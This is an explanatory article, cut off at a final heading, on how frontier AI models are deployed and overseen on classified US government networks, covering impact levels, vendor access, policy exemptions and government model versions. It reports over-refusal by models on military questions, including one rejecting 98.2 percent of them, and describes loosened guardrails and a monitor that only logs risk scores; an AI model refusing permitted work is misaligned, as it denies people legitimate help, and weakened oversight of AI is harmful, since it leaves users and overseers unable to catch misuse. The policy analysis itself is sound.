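# Oversight of frontier AI models on classified and air-gapped government networks

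## What does it mean to run a frontier model on a classified network?

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models built so far. Most people know these models as online chat assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and xAI's Grok. Since 2024 the United States government has also run some of them on classified networks, which hold secret or top-secret information and are closed to anyone without a security clearance. Some of the models on these networks are the same ones the public uses, while others are versions that developers train or configure for government customers and don't offer to anyone else.

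Most of what the public knows concerns one customer, the US Department of Defense. The Trump administration calls it the Department of War, though an official name change would require an act of Congress (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). Much of the department's demand for AI is clerical. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon policy adviser, mentioned briefing papers, rigid forms and talking points in DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026). Other uses are much closer to combat and espionage. Anthropic said in a February 2026 statement that national security agencies used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations, among other things.

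When a public model misbehaves, the company that runs it, the researchers who test it, journalists, and users can all notice. Inside a classified network, most of these people are absent, and the rest may not be free to talk about what they see. How much oversight is possible depends a good deal on practical matters, such as who holds the model's files and whose staff can enter the building.

### Levels of secrecy and the air gap

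The US government sorts sensitive information into three main levels, confidential, secret and top secret, according to the German broadcaster DW. The level reflects how much disclosure could harm national security. To see a file, a person needs both a clearance at the right level and a work reason to see it. The most sensitive programs also have their own lists of who may know about them.

For cloud computing, where a customer rents computers and software in a provider's data centers, the Pentagon uses a second scale. The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which writes the security rules for the department's cloud services, defines a set of Impact Levels (IL) in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). Each level combines the sensitivity of the information with the damage that would follow if someone leaked it, altered it or cut off access to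 it. IL2 is for public and low-sensitivity data. IL4 covers controlled unclassified information, which is not secret but which a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires or permits agencies to protect. IL5 covers the same sort of information where its owner wants stronger protection, and also unclassified data from national security systems, a legal category that takes in government systems for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified work. IL6 covers classified information up to secret. (The current scale has no IL1 or IL3.)

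DISA's published scale stops at secret. For missions above that level, DISA directs readers to the intelligence agencies' own cloud services. Pentagon officials also speak of an "IL7", which DefenseScoop describes as the most stringent level, for top-secret and other highly sensitive information. Anyone can read DISA's requirements for a secret-level cloud, but its public guide has no equivalent for IL7.

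The most important boundary for oversight is between IL5 and IL6. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's best-known AI service, has operated at IL5, so news reports about its very large number of users describe unclassified work.

An air gap is the separation of a network from the internet and other outside networks, so that data cross only by a controlled transfer. An air-gapped cloud can serve many people in many places without connecting them to the internet. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, a cloud provider at the secret level must use dedicated equipment in facilities fit for classified work, keep it physically apart from the equipment of customers outside the federal government, and connect it only to SIPRNet, the department's secret-level network. Microsoft's product at this level, Azure Government Secret, spans three regions more than 500 miles apart,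 and US citizens with clearances operate it.

Amazon Web Services (AWS) runs secret and top-secret regions of its cloud, and Anthropic's *Claude for government* lists Claude as available in both. DISA allows only companies under federal contract to provide an IL6 cloud, and the public cannot buy time on one. But DISA expects the infrastructure to be an exact or close copy of what the same company sells commercially, which helps explain how a model built for the commercial market can run there without being rebuilt.

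A classified network's isolation restricts what leaves the network as well as what enters it. It is meant to keep secrets from getting out, and a log of what users asked a model, or a record of a strange answer, may contain secrets.

### How a model gets in

A trained model is a set of files containing its weights, the very many numbers adjusted during training. Anyone with the weights, suitable chips and the right software can run the model. For a public service, the developer or its cloud partner keeps the weights on internet-connected servers and sends customers only the answers. A classified network cannot send questions to those servers, so the weights have to be copied onto computers inside the network.

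The developer therefore gives a copy of the model to a company that already works on classified networks. This may be a cloud provider, such as Amazon or Microsoft, or a prime contractor, the firm that holds the main contract with an agency and brings in other suppliers. Anthropic used both routes for Claude, which reached the Pentagon's classified work through Palantir, a data-analysis contractor, and ran on Amazon's cloud. Anthropic describes its models as "software components, not cloud services," because they run inside an environment that the government has approved in another organization's name.

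Approval takes two steps under DISA's rules. DISA first assesses the cloud service and, if satisfied, grants a provisional authorization. At IL4 and above, some part of the department must sponsor the provider before the assessment can start. An official in the office that wants to use the service then signs an authorization to operate, accepting the remaining risk to the office's information. The provisional authorization covers a particular service, not the company that sells it. If one company's application runs on a second company's platform in a third company's data center, DISA applies its requirements to all three. In both steps, officials judge whether the system is secure enough to hold the information, not how the model behaves.

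Users reach the model through a platform, which is software that provides a chat window or other interface and controls which documents and tools the model can use. They never handle the weights. The main platform on unclassified networks is GenAI.mil, and an important one on classified networks is the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for military intelligence and targeting.

The platform a model runs on can make a large difference to what it can do. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), a US official speaking anonymously complained that GenAI.mil offered no way to connect other programs to the model, build agents (models set up to carry out tasks over several steps) or use the model inside an email inbox. The official paid for Claude at home and estimated that 20 minutes there equaled four hours on government systems. The department,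 however, counts hundreds of thousands of agents on GenAI.mil, so quite possibly it and the official mean different things by the word. Either way, an overseer cannot tell what a model can access or do on a network just from knowing which model it is.

A model on a classified network becomes outdated because its weights do not change with use, while the developer keeps improving the public version. Upgrading it means bringing in another full set of weights to replace the old one. The filters around a model are separate software, which someone with access can update more often. On the unclassified side, Anthropic says its Claude for Government application typically receives new models shortly after their commercial release, and that Amazon authorizes each model separately for the AWS government cloud. A new model can respond differently from its predecessor to the same question, so an agency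 can learn only a limited amount about it from tests of the old one.

### Three arrangements

Consider who can see what under three ways of running the same model.

In an ordinary commercial service, requests travel over the internet to servers run by the developer or its cloud partner. The developer can operate runtime safeguards, which are classifiers, filters and logs that monitor or block inputs and outputs. It can close the accounts of customers who break its usage policy, the contractual rules on what they may do with the model. It can also fix or withdraw a faulty model for everyone at once. Anthropic says it has shut down cyberattacks, sponsored by the Chinese Communist Party, that tried to abuse Claude, which would be hard to do without seeing some of the traffic.

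A second arrangement puts the model in a classified cloud and gives some of the vendor's staff clearances to work there. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes its Pentagon deal this way. The deployment is cloud-only, with no models on edge devices, meaning hardware in the field such as a vehicle or a drone. OpenAI runs the safeguards itself and can update its classifiers, its engineers work alongside the government, and safety researchers with clearances stay "in the loop". As of March 2026, the agreement did not cover the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, which would need a new agreement.

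Contract documents support part of this account. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes an amendment dated February 27, 2026 under which OpenAI embeds engineers with the military, potentially as far forward as combatant commands. The government blacked out the amendment's entire "System Oversight" section, and the public cannot check what OpenAI's staff may look at or whom they may tell.

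In a fully disconnected installation, the vendor hands over the model and has no presence afterwards. Axios' *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic described a similar situation to a federal appeals court in Washington. The company said that once the Pentagon has deployed its technology, Anthropic cannot see or technically control it and has no "kill switch", and that the Pentagon can test models beforehand. Developers of open-weight models, who publish the weights for anyone to download, can be even less involved, since an agency could install one without the developer knowing.

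Neither company's account is a neutral technical description. OpenAI was defending an unpopular contract and wanted to show that it kept control. Anthropic had been accused of being a potential source of interference in military operations and wanted to show that it couldn't interfere. Anthropic's account at least comes from a court filing, where a false statement has legal consequences.

A secret-level cloud has no link to the internet under either OpenAI's arrangement or Anthropic's. The arrangements differ in whether the developer has people working inside the classified network and in what its contract lets them do, and both of those can change without any change to the hardware.

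### Who has run what, 2024 to 2026

Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic was the first to get onto the Pentagon's classified systems. Details of the early period come mainly from the company. In its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), filed in a lawsuit against the government, Anthropic says that partnerships with national security contractors have brought Claude into the classified systems of the Pentagon and other agencies since 2024. It announced its partnership with Palantir and AWS in November 2024. Anthropic also says that in 2024 it became the first frontier developer to work with the Department of Energy on evaluating a model in a top-secret environment. This was a test, not a working deployment, but it shows that models can be evaluated inside classified environments.

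In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a set of models built for national security customers. A person familiar with the product told Nextgov/FCW that the models could run in top-secret settings (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*). Until then, government customers had been using two models from the ordinary Claude 3 family through Amazon.

The next month, the Pentagon brought in more firms. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*, named the four that won contracts: Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each contract was for prototypes and was worth up to $200 million. The papers that The Intercept obtained show that the companies could receive briefings on military missions and threats, and that they agreed to brief the Pentagon on how their models performed and what risks the next ones might bring.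 The prototypes later became the basis of tools on the department's classified networks.

GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, for a potential user base of more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors. The department counted over 1.3 million users by May 2026, and two months later Kelley (2026) reported almost 1.7 million in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*. OpenAI announced a custom ChatGPT for the platform on February 9, 2026, in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), but it did not go live until August 31, together with Grok. That lag of more than six months, at an unclassified level, shows that an announcement does not mean a model is already in use.

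By then the government was ending its use of Anthropic's models. After a dispute over contractual limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, the president and the secretary of war designated the company a supply chain risk. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, dates the designations to February 27 and March 3, 2026. OpenAI reached its agreement for classified networks on February 27.

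The largest expansion came on May 1, when the War Department announced in *Classified Networks AI Agreements* that eight companies would deploy their technology on its IL6 and IL7 networks: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Some reports list seven because the department left Oracle out of its first announcement that morning and added it later the same day, according to Federal News Network.

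The department calls all eight companies frontier AI companies, but they may not each be supplying a model. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, distinguished between proprietary model companies, open-source providers, and infrastructure companies such as Microsoft and AWS when he described the deals to CNBC. OpenAI, Google, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, make leading proprietary models. Reflection is a startup that makes open models. NVIDIA is best known for its chips, and Oracle for databases and cloud services.

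Signing the agreements did not put anything into service either. DefenseScoop could not establish which of the eight already had authorization to deploy on classified networks, and Pentagon spokespeople did not answer its questions. Andrew Mapes, then the acting deputy to the department's chief AI officer, told Federal News Network that the plan was to bring GenAI.mil itself up to IL6 and IL7, with more models. If that happens, a very broad workforce could get a general-purpose assistant on classified networks. The known classified uses have so far run largely through specialist systems such as Maven.

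Better evidence of which models were running came on September 10, when Michael told reporters that about 90 percent of the department's classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. He said Maven had switched months before and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month. He added that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok much faster than both. His comparison of the models deserves little weight because he was a party to the dispute. But his remarks, which Vincent attributes to him by name, indicate that military users had access to OpenAI's and xAI's models on a system that had relied on Claude.

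Claude remains available on at least one classified cloud after the Pentagon's switch. Anthropic still lists its government versions for classified environments on AWS and says the designation does not bind agencies outside the department. The company does not say which of those agencies use them or for what.

### The ordinary channels of oversight

Five channels provide most of the oversight of a frontier model in public use. Outside evaluation is testing by someone other than the developer. *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes an agreement by Google, Microsoft and xAI to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine new models before release. In incident reporting, people who notice a failure tell those who can fix it and others running the same model. In developer monitoring, the company that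 built the model watches how customers use it and steps in when it finds abuse or a fault. Legislative scrutiny allows elected representatives to question officials, demand documents and attach conditions to funding. Public scrutiny comes from journalists, researchers, litigants and ordinary users. The Intercept had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act for its 400-odd pages of contract documents, many of them heavily redacted.

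## Which AI rules apply to classified systems, and which exempt them?

US government agencies that use AI follow a mix of statutes, presidential memoranda, instructions from the White House's budget office and their own departments' policies. Most rules that require testing or public disclosure do not apply to national security systems, so the definition of that term largely determines which systems are exempt.

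### What counts as a national security system

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 defines a national security system. A system qualifies if it involves intelligence activities, codes and codebreaking for national security, command of military forces, or equipment that forms part of a weapon, or if it is critical to a military or intelligence mission. It also qualifies if the government protects it at all times as classified. The definition covers systems that contractors run for an agency, so a model in Amazon's or Microsoft's classified cloud has the same legal status as one on the government's own computers.

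Congress excluded routine administrative software, such as payroll and personnel systems, only from the category of systems critical to a mission. It made no such exception for software on classified networks. If a sergeant uses a chatbot to draft a leave request, the chatbot is part of a national security system when it runs on a secret network, but usually not when it runs on an ordinary office network.

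Some unclassified systems also qualify because of their function, so an exemption for national security systems reaches somewhat further than the classified networks.

### The budget office's rules

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets the general rules for AI in federal agencies. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) sets the strictest requirements for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using such AI, an agency must test it under realistic conditions and assess its likely effects in writing, including effects on privacy and civil liberties. If the AI cannot meet the minimum practices, the agency must stop using it. A chief AI officer can waive a requirement but must tell OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary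 of the waiver where law and policy allow.

None of this applies to AI that an agency uses as a component of a national security system. A model that answers questions on a secret network almost certainly fits that description.

OMB also exempts some organizations regardless of the network. The intelligence agencies don't have to follow the high-impact practices even on unclassified systems, although OMB encourages them to. Most agencies must list their uses of AI every year and publish a version of the list, but the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt. The Pentagon therefore doesn't have to publish a list of even its uses of GenAI.mil, its unclassified service. It must still apply the high-impact practices to any use of GenAI.mil outside a national security system.

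OMB's companion purchasing rules, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), also exclude national security systems and don't cover the intelligence agencies at all. Where the rules apply, agencies must involve staff from several fields in a purchase, and their contracts must bar vendors from training public models on nonpublic government data without consent. A classified contract can include the same protections, but OMB doesn't require them.

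In December 2025, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) added contract requirements for language models. Agencies had to add these requirements to their purchasing policies by March 11, 2026. The executive order behind them told OMB to make exceptions for national security systems as appropriate. The Pentagon has since told its AI office to write benchmarks for "model objectivity" and use them in choosing models, so classified purchases may face a similar test even if they are exempt from OMB's requirements.

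OMB's reason for the main exemption is that other policies govern national security systems, and it names three: the Pentagon's responsible AI strategy, the intelligence agencies' principles of AI ethics, and the defense directive on autonomous weapons. That justifies the exemption only if those policies impose comparable duties, and much of their content has changed since OMB wrote its memorandum.

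### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

For about 19 months, one presidential policy covered most of the gap. President Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 in October 2024, and a companion document, the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, contained most of the working rules. The framework applied to AI used as a component of a national security system, which OMB's rules exclude.

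It banned some uses of AI, such as tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights, or removing human control from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Other uses, such as labeling someone a suspected terrorist, counted as high-impact. For these, agencies had to assess the risks, test the system, train its operators and keep monitoring it. Chief AI officers could waive these minimum practices in writing. Each agency also had to list its high-impact uses every year and report them to the president's national security adviser. The public could read and object to the rules but would not see the list.

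Neither document is still in force. On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance". The new text does not name the framework, but "associated guidance" presumably includes it.

NSPM-11 applies to classified deployments and creates its own duties. Agencies must test AI systems and ensure they are reliable and controllable, and the memorandum defines controllability to include the ability to monitor and correct a system. Agencies may not use AI to censor, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance. Commanders and agency heads are accountable for compliance. But the public text has no list of banned uses like the framework's, and a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law. The memorandum also creates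 no legal rights against the government, so nobody can sue to enforce it.

Agencies must also ensure that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without federal knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless an agency head grants a waiver of up to a year.

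The White House left most of the detail to later documents. A governance policy for AI in national security systems and a classified annex were both due within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. (The 2024 memorandum also had a classified annex.) The policy is supposed to be as consistent with M-25-21 as appropriate, so it could bring back impact assessments and testing rules much like those in M-25-21, which OMB doesn't apply to these systems. NSPM-11 doesn't require the government to publish the policy. If the policy is late, the 2024 framework doesn't come back into force in the meantime.

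Outside readers disagree about the direction of White House policy. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC dismisses the memorandum's assurances about constitutional rights as lip service. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, groups the memorandum with an executive order on AI security from the same week and sees a more cautious administration than the one that took office in 2025. These views can be reconciled, because the White House has become more careful about whether AI works and who controls it while dropping the most specific public limits on what agencies may do with it.

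### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 is older and narrower, and it applies whether or not a system is classified. The January 2023 version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), replaced one from 2012. It covers weapons with autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, and its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Developers must test these weapons rigorously. Senior officials must also review and approve some autonomous weapons, and the department created a working group to support those reviews, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

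The directive is hard to apply to language models because it covers "weapon systems". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A model that summarizes intelligence or suggests targets to an officer is probably outside the directive, even if the officer nearly always agrees with it. The directive also excludes cyber operations, which Anthropic has reported as one of Claude's uses.

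Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) objects that the directive does not apply to the CIA, which has played an active role in armed drone operations. The group also asked the department to make its weapons reviews transparent and limit the use of waivers.

The directive is policy, not statute, so the department can rewrite it without asking Congress. NSPM-11 ordered an update within 90 days and a review every year after that. In July 2026, Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* still gave January 2023 as the date of the last revision. Some senators want rules the department can't change on its own. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes a defense bill that would put some of the directive's testing rules for fully autonomous weapons into law. The bill would also require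 reports to Congress and human judgment, but it wouldn't specify what that judgment involves.

### "Any lawful use"

The rule with the most direct effect on AI companies was the AI strategy that Secretary of War Pete Hegseth issued on January 9, 2026 (Department of War, 2026). It applies to the whole department, including its classified work, and directed the department to use models without vendor usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. Officials had 180 days, until July 8, to add standard "any lawful use" language to every department contract for AI services.

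Without the clause, an agency using a commercial model had to follow the law, its own internal policies, and the vendor's usage policy. The clause removes only the vendor's limits, so anything that was illegal before is still illegal.

The change matters most where the law is permissive or unclear. For example, no US statute generally requires a human to approve each strike by an autonomous weapon, so the main specific limit on the military is Directive 3000.09, which the department can revise. On surveillance, Anthropic told the department that AI makes possible things that existing law was not written to address. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the company also worried that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. A contractual ban on mass surveillance covers such cases even if the law doesn't. Under "any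 lawful use", the surveillance only has to be legal, and government lawyers will usually be the first to judge whether it is, based on facts that may be classified.

The department defends the clause by arguing that vendors shouldn't decide how the military uses AI. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns and would never hold a veto over the department. The argument has considerable merit. Without the clause, an unelected company could withhold a tool from the military for reasons that Congress and the courts had never accepted. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly agreed that military decisions belong to the department and not to private companies. He objected partly because Anthropic didn't think Claude was reliable enough to run lethal autonomous weapons, given the consequences of a mistake.

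The clause removed less oversight than it might seem. As the court confirmed, Anthropic couldn't see directly how the Pentagon used its model, so it had little means of checking whether the department kept to the restrictions. The company had also agreed to drop most of the restrictions before talks broke down. Still, a written promise gives an official a reason to refuse an order that would break it, and gives the vendor a claim if a breach becomes known.

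Refusing the clause doesn't prevent the use a vendor objects to. The court ruled for Anthropic in August 2026 but noted that the department is free to choose its AI vendors, and several others were available.

The strategy also weakened the internal policies that the clause relies on. Hegseth created a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can waive requirements that don't come from statute. The "blockers" he wanted removed included test and evaluation, certification, and authorizations to operate. He also told staff to accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't quite do what its users intend. Taken literally, the board's authority could extend to parts of Directive 3000.09. Unlike OMB's rules, the strategy doesn't require waivers to be published.

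### Europe and the US states

The European Union exempts military AI by purpose. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes systems that anyone, including a private contractor, markets, puts into service or uses exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. If a company sells one system to both an army and the public, its purpose isn't exclusively military, so the act still covers the sale to the public. The act also covers a system built for an army if a police force later uses it for ordinary law enforcement. A US agency's exemption depends more on the network, so moving a clerical chatbot onto a classified network is enough to take it out of OMB's rules. To exempt the same chatbot in the EU, a defense ministry would have to argue that its clerical work was itself a defense purpose.

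The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Under Article 3, countries need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect democratic institutions and international law, including human rights obligations. An intelligence service's language model is therefore subject to at least this general condition. The convention excludes national defense entirely, so it places no conditions on an army's language model.

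California and New York regulate the developer, not the agency that buys the model. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to publish a report when they deploy a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. "Deploy" includes making the model available to a third party, so the requirement, as written, could cover a government version supplied to the Pentagon. But developers may redact material to protect national security, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. A secrecy clause in such a contract could therefore override the duty to publish. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also regulates large developers. Neither state can regulate how a federal agency operates, because the US Constitution puts federal law above state law.

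### Are the exemptions justified?

Governments have a strong argument against publishing inventories and waivers for classified AI systems. An inventory entry might reveal to an adversary which agency can translate which intercepted language, and a waiver might reveal where a system fails. The EU's authority to regulate these systems is also in question, because its treaties leave national security to the member states.

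But the need for secrecy doesn't justify skipping a test, because agencies can keep the results private. OMB could have required the intelligence agencies to write impact assessments and keep them secret. The 2024 framework did something close to this, with public rules and private inventories, which suggests that agencies can follow general rules without full disclosure.

Cybersecurity offers another comparison. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) requires national security systems to meet or exceed the ordinary federal standards for protecting information, unless a committee of senior officials decides otherwise. Agencies must also keep a yearly inventory of these systems and make it available to the director of the National Security Agency, but the inventory doesn't cover how people use AI on them. The government evidently thinks it can apply common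 cybersecurity standards inside classified networks, which makes it harder to explain why testing AI models for harm to people's rights should be so different.

Critics mainly object that the exemptions apply where mistakes could do the most harm. OMB's definition of high-impact AI includes effects on human life and on classified information. A civilian agency that uses AI to screen benefit claims must test it, assess its effects and publish a summary of any waiver. A military command that uses a model on a secret network to help choose targets has none of these duties under OMB's rules. The command must still obey the law of war, and it may well test its models more thoroughly than the benefits agency does, but the public has no legal right to an inventory or waiver notice that would show whether it does.

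## How do government versions differ from the public models?

Most general testing rules exempt classified systems, so outsiders who want to know how a model behaves on a classified network must rely on the tests that developers publish. Those tests cover the public models, so they are a good guide to a government version only if it behaves like the public one.

### What a developer can change

The deepest change is to the model's weights. A developer usually starts with a finished general model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on a smaller set of chosen examples. Fine-tuning can add skills, such as reading a regional dialect, and can change how often the model refuses requests it could carry out. Developers train public models to refuse requests that look dangerous, but a lot of ordinary military work also looks dangerous. For example, an officer planning to clear a minefield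 may ask questions similar to an amateur bomb-maker's.

*Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on questions developed by veterans of the US Army and special forces. Results varied widely, and one model rejected 98.2 percent of the questions outright, the highest rate in the test.

A developer can also leave the weights alone and change the system instructions, the text the model receives before the user's request. The developer might use them to tell the model that its users are cleared analysts and that documents marked secret are normal. The company that runs the platform can often edit these instructions too.

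The developer can also loosen, replace or leave out the runtime safeguards. A change to the usage policy affects what the customer is allowed to do with the model, but not how the model behaves.

When a model refuses a request, the user may not know which of these layers caused the refusal. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) encountered refusals while using the ordinary commercial version of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to make the model usable for the agency's mission, but the court didn't record what they changed.

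### Claude Gov

The best-documented government version is Anthropic's Claude Gov, which the Pentagon began using in March 2025, three months before the company announced it. Anthropic said the models understand intelligence and defense documents better, are stronger in some languages and dialects, interpret cybersecurity data better, and "refuse less when engaging with classified information". Ordinary Claude models may decline to work with classified material, which makes them nearly useless to an analyst who handles little else.

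Anthropic later described a broader one. In its March 2026 complaint against the government, Anthropic said Claude Gov was less prone to refuse requests that it would prohibit for civilians, and its examples included military operations and threat analysis as well as classified documents. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in a second lawsuit the next month, refers to "different safety guardrails". None of this contradicts the announcement, but someone who had read only the announcement would have expected a narrower change. (Anthropic was also trying to show the courts how accommodating it had been, so it had no reason to play the difference down.)

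According to the district court, commercial Claude has safety training, safeguards that can detect and sometimes interrupt harmful activity, and a usage policy. Claude Gov has some of this protection, but its monitoring safeguard only records risk scores and cannot intervene. The court also said that, as of January 2026, the usage policy for the Pentagon's platform partners had fewer restrictions than the commercial one. It allowed foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

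The looser policy and the lower refusal rate serve the same purpose, since permission to do something is worth little if the model won't help. But they need not match. Fine-tuning is imprecise, and it could leave a model refusing work that the policy allows or helping with work that the policy forbids. Researchers can't check this from outside, because Anthropic limits access to people who work in classified environments. (The court also mentions a 2025 agreement to deliver "Claude Gov" to all three branches of government. That is hard to square with the restriction, and it may refer to the unclassified Claude for Government.)

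Anthropic said in the announcement that Claude Gov went through the "same rigorous safety testing" as its other models. Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* indicates that this testing normally covers deception, unexpected new capabilities, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into dropping its restrictions) and misuse such as fraud or inciting violence.

Anthropic built Claude Gov to refuse less, so it can't have produced the same results as the public models on the same tests of refusals. Some refusals that count as passes for a public model would count as faults in Claude Gov. Tests designed for the public may also miss the extra uses that the government policy permits. Anthropic told the court that it had not trained or tested Claude or Claude Gov for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight, a use it had banned. It permitted offensive cyber operations but mentioned no tests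 specific to them in its announcement.

### The Pentagon's request for "minimal refusal rates"

When OpenAI defended its Pentagon agreement in February 2026, it said it would not supply models with their "guardrails off" or without safety training, whereas other labs had reduced their guardrails and relied mainly on usage policies. That description of other labs is partly true of Claude Gov, although it still has some safety training. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called OpenAI's safety layer "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo. Outsiders couldn't judge who was right because, as The Intercept (2026) pointed out in March, OpenAI had released only snippets of its contract.

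*The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a heavily redacted amendment to OpenAI's 2025 prototype contract, in which the Pentagon sought a version of the company's technology with "minimal refusal rates". The amendment, numbered P00003, became public in September through The Intercept's freedom-of-information lawsuit.

OpenAI and the Pentagon both say the document was a draft. OpenAI spokesperson Nate Evans said the signed contract doesn't include the language because the company rejected it and the department agreed to remove it.

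There are reasons to doubt this. The Intercept asked only for final, executed documents, and none it received was marked as a draft. In a separate document dated February 6, 2026, which both sides signed, OpenAI agreed to the contents of P00003. When The Intercept asked whether the version with the clause was final, a Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that it was the signed and executed contract. Hours later, after The Intercept contacted OpenAI, the lawyer withdrew the confirmation and said the department needed more time to investigate.

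Only the executed text would settle the question. The signed document is weaker evidence than it looks, because a draft and a final text could both be numbered P00003. The lawyer may also have assumed that anything the Pentagon released as final was final. The flat denial from both parties to the contract deserves some weight, although both had an interest in making it.

But by saying that it rejected the department's proposal, OpenAI confirmed that the Pentagon had asked for such a model. It is unclear whether the Pentagon wanted a model that rarely refuses legitimate requests by mistake, as almost any customer would, or one that rarely refuses anything. OpenAI has promised not to supply models without safety training, but a safety-trained model could still refuse very little. The February 6 document also predates OpenAI's agreement for classified networks by three weeks, so even a signed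 clause wouldn't prove what OpenAI later installed there.

### Google and xAI

The public knows much less about what Google and xAI supply. In the 2025 contracts with all four companies, which The Intercept obtained, the Pentagon hoped the work would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. It therefore expected the companies to adapt their models as well as provide access to them. The released documents don't show whether Google or xAI has done so for classified networks, and neither company answered The Intercept's questions about its contract. The Gemini or Grok on a secret network could be a fine-tuned version, the commercial model with different filters, or the unchanged commercial model.

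OpenAI's released papers include a section on system oversight that Google's and xAI's lack. Google's and xAI's deals may still contain one, because OpenAI's section appears in its amendment for classified networks, and The Intercept was still waiting for the other companies' equivalent amendments.

### Who documents the difference?

Developers describe their public models in system cards, which report how they tested each model and what they found. Anthropic says it publishes one with each model release, but it is unclear whether it counts a government version as a release. When it announced Claude Gov, it gave no test results and didn't refer to a system card. It also didn't name the public model it had started from, so readers don't know which public system card to use for comparison.

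Anthropic also publishes risk reports under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties its safeguards to how dangerous its models could be. It describes the first report as an evaluation of the catastrophic risk from "Anthropic's AI systems". That phrase is broad enough to include Claude Gov, but it doesn't establish that Anthropic assessed the government version separately. Even if the report fully covered Claude Gov, it would leave most questions about military use unanswered, because it concentrates on a small number of catastrophic risks. Other failures, such as mistranslating an intercepted phone call, could also do serious harm.

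*Claude's Constitution*, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants its models to have, applies to the company's "mainline, general-access" models. Anthropic says some models for specialized uses don't fully fit it. It doesn't name them, but Claude Gov is an obvious candidate because it is specialized and closed to the general public. If so, the public has no comparable account of how the version that intelligence agencies use should behave.

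OpenAI's principles for national security partnerships list "model behavior specifications" among the safeguards it may use. The company plans to build a body of precedents, like case law, as it applies the principles to particular deals. It promises to share these precedents within the company, subject to legal and security limits, but does not commit to publishing tests of a government version.

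California's SB 53 may eventually require some disclosure, but only if a fine-tuned government version counts as "substantially modified" and the developer doesn't redact the details.

The Pentagon has evidence about the version it uses. According to the district court, the department and outside cloud providers test each new Claude model before approving it for operations. They give it prompts that resemble real work and compare its responses with baselines and human answers. Anthropic doesn't run or supervise these tests and only responds to feedback and requests. Anthropic therefore knows most about how the model was trained, while the department knows most about how it performs on military tasks, and neither has to publish this information.

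### When do public results carry over?

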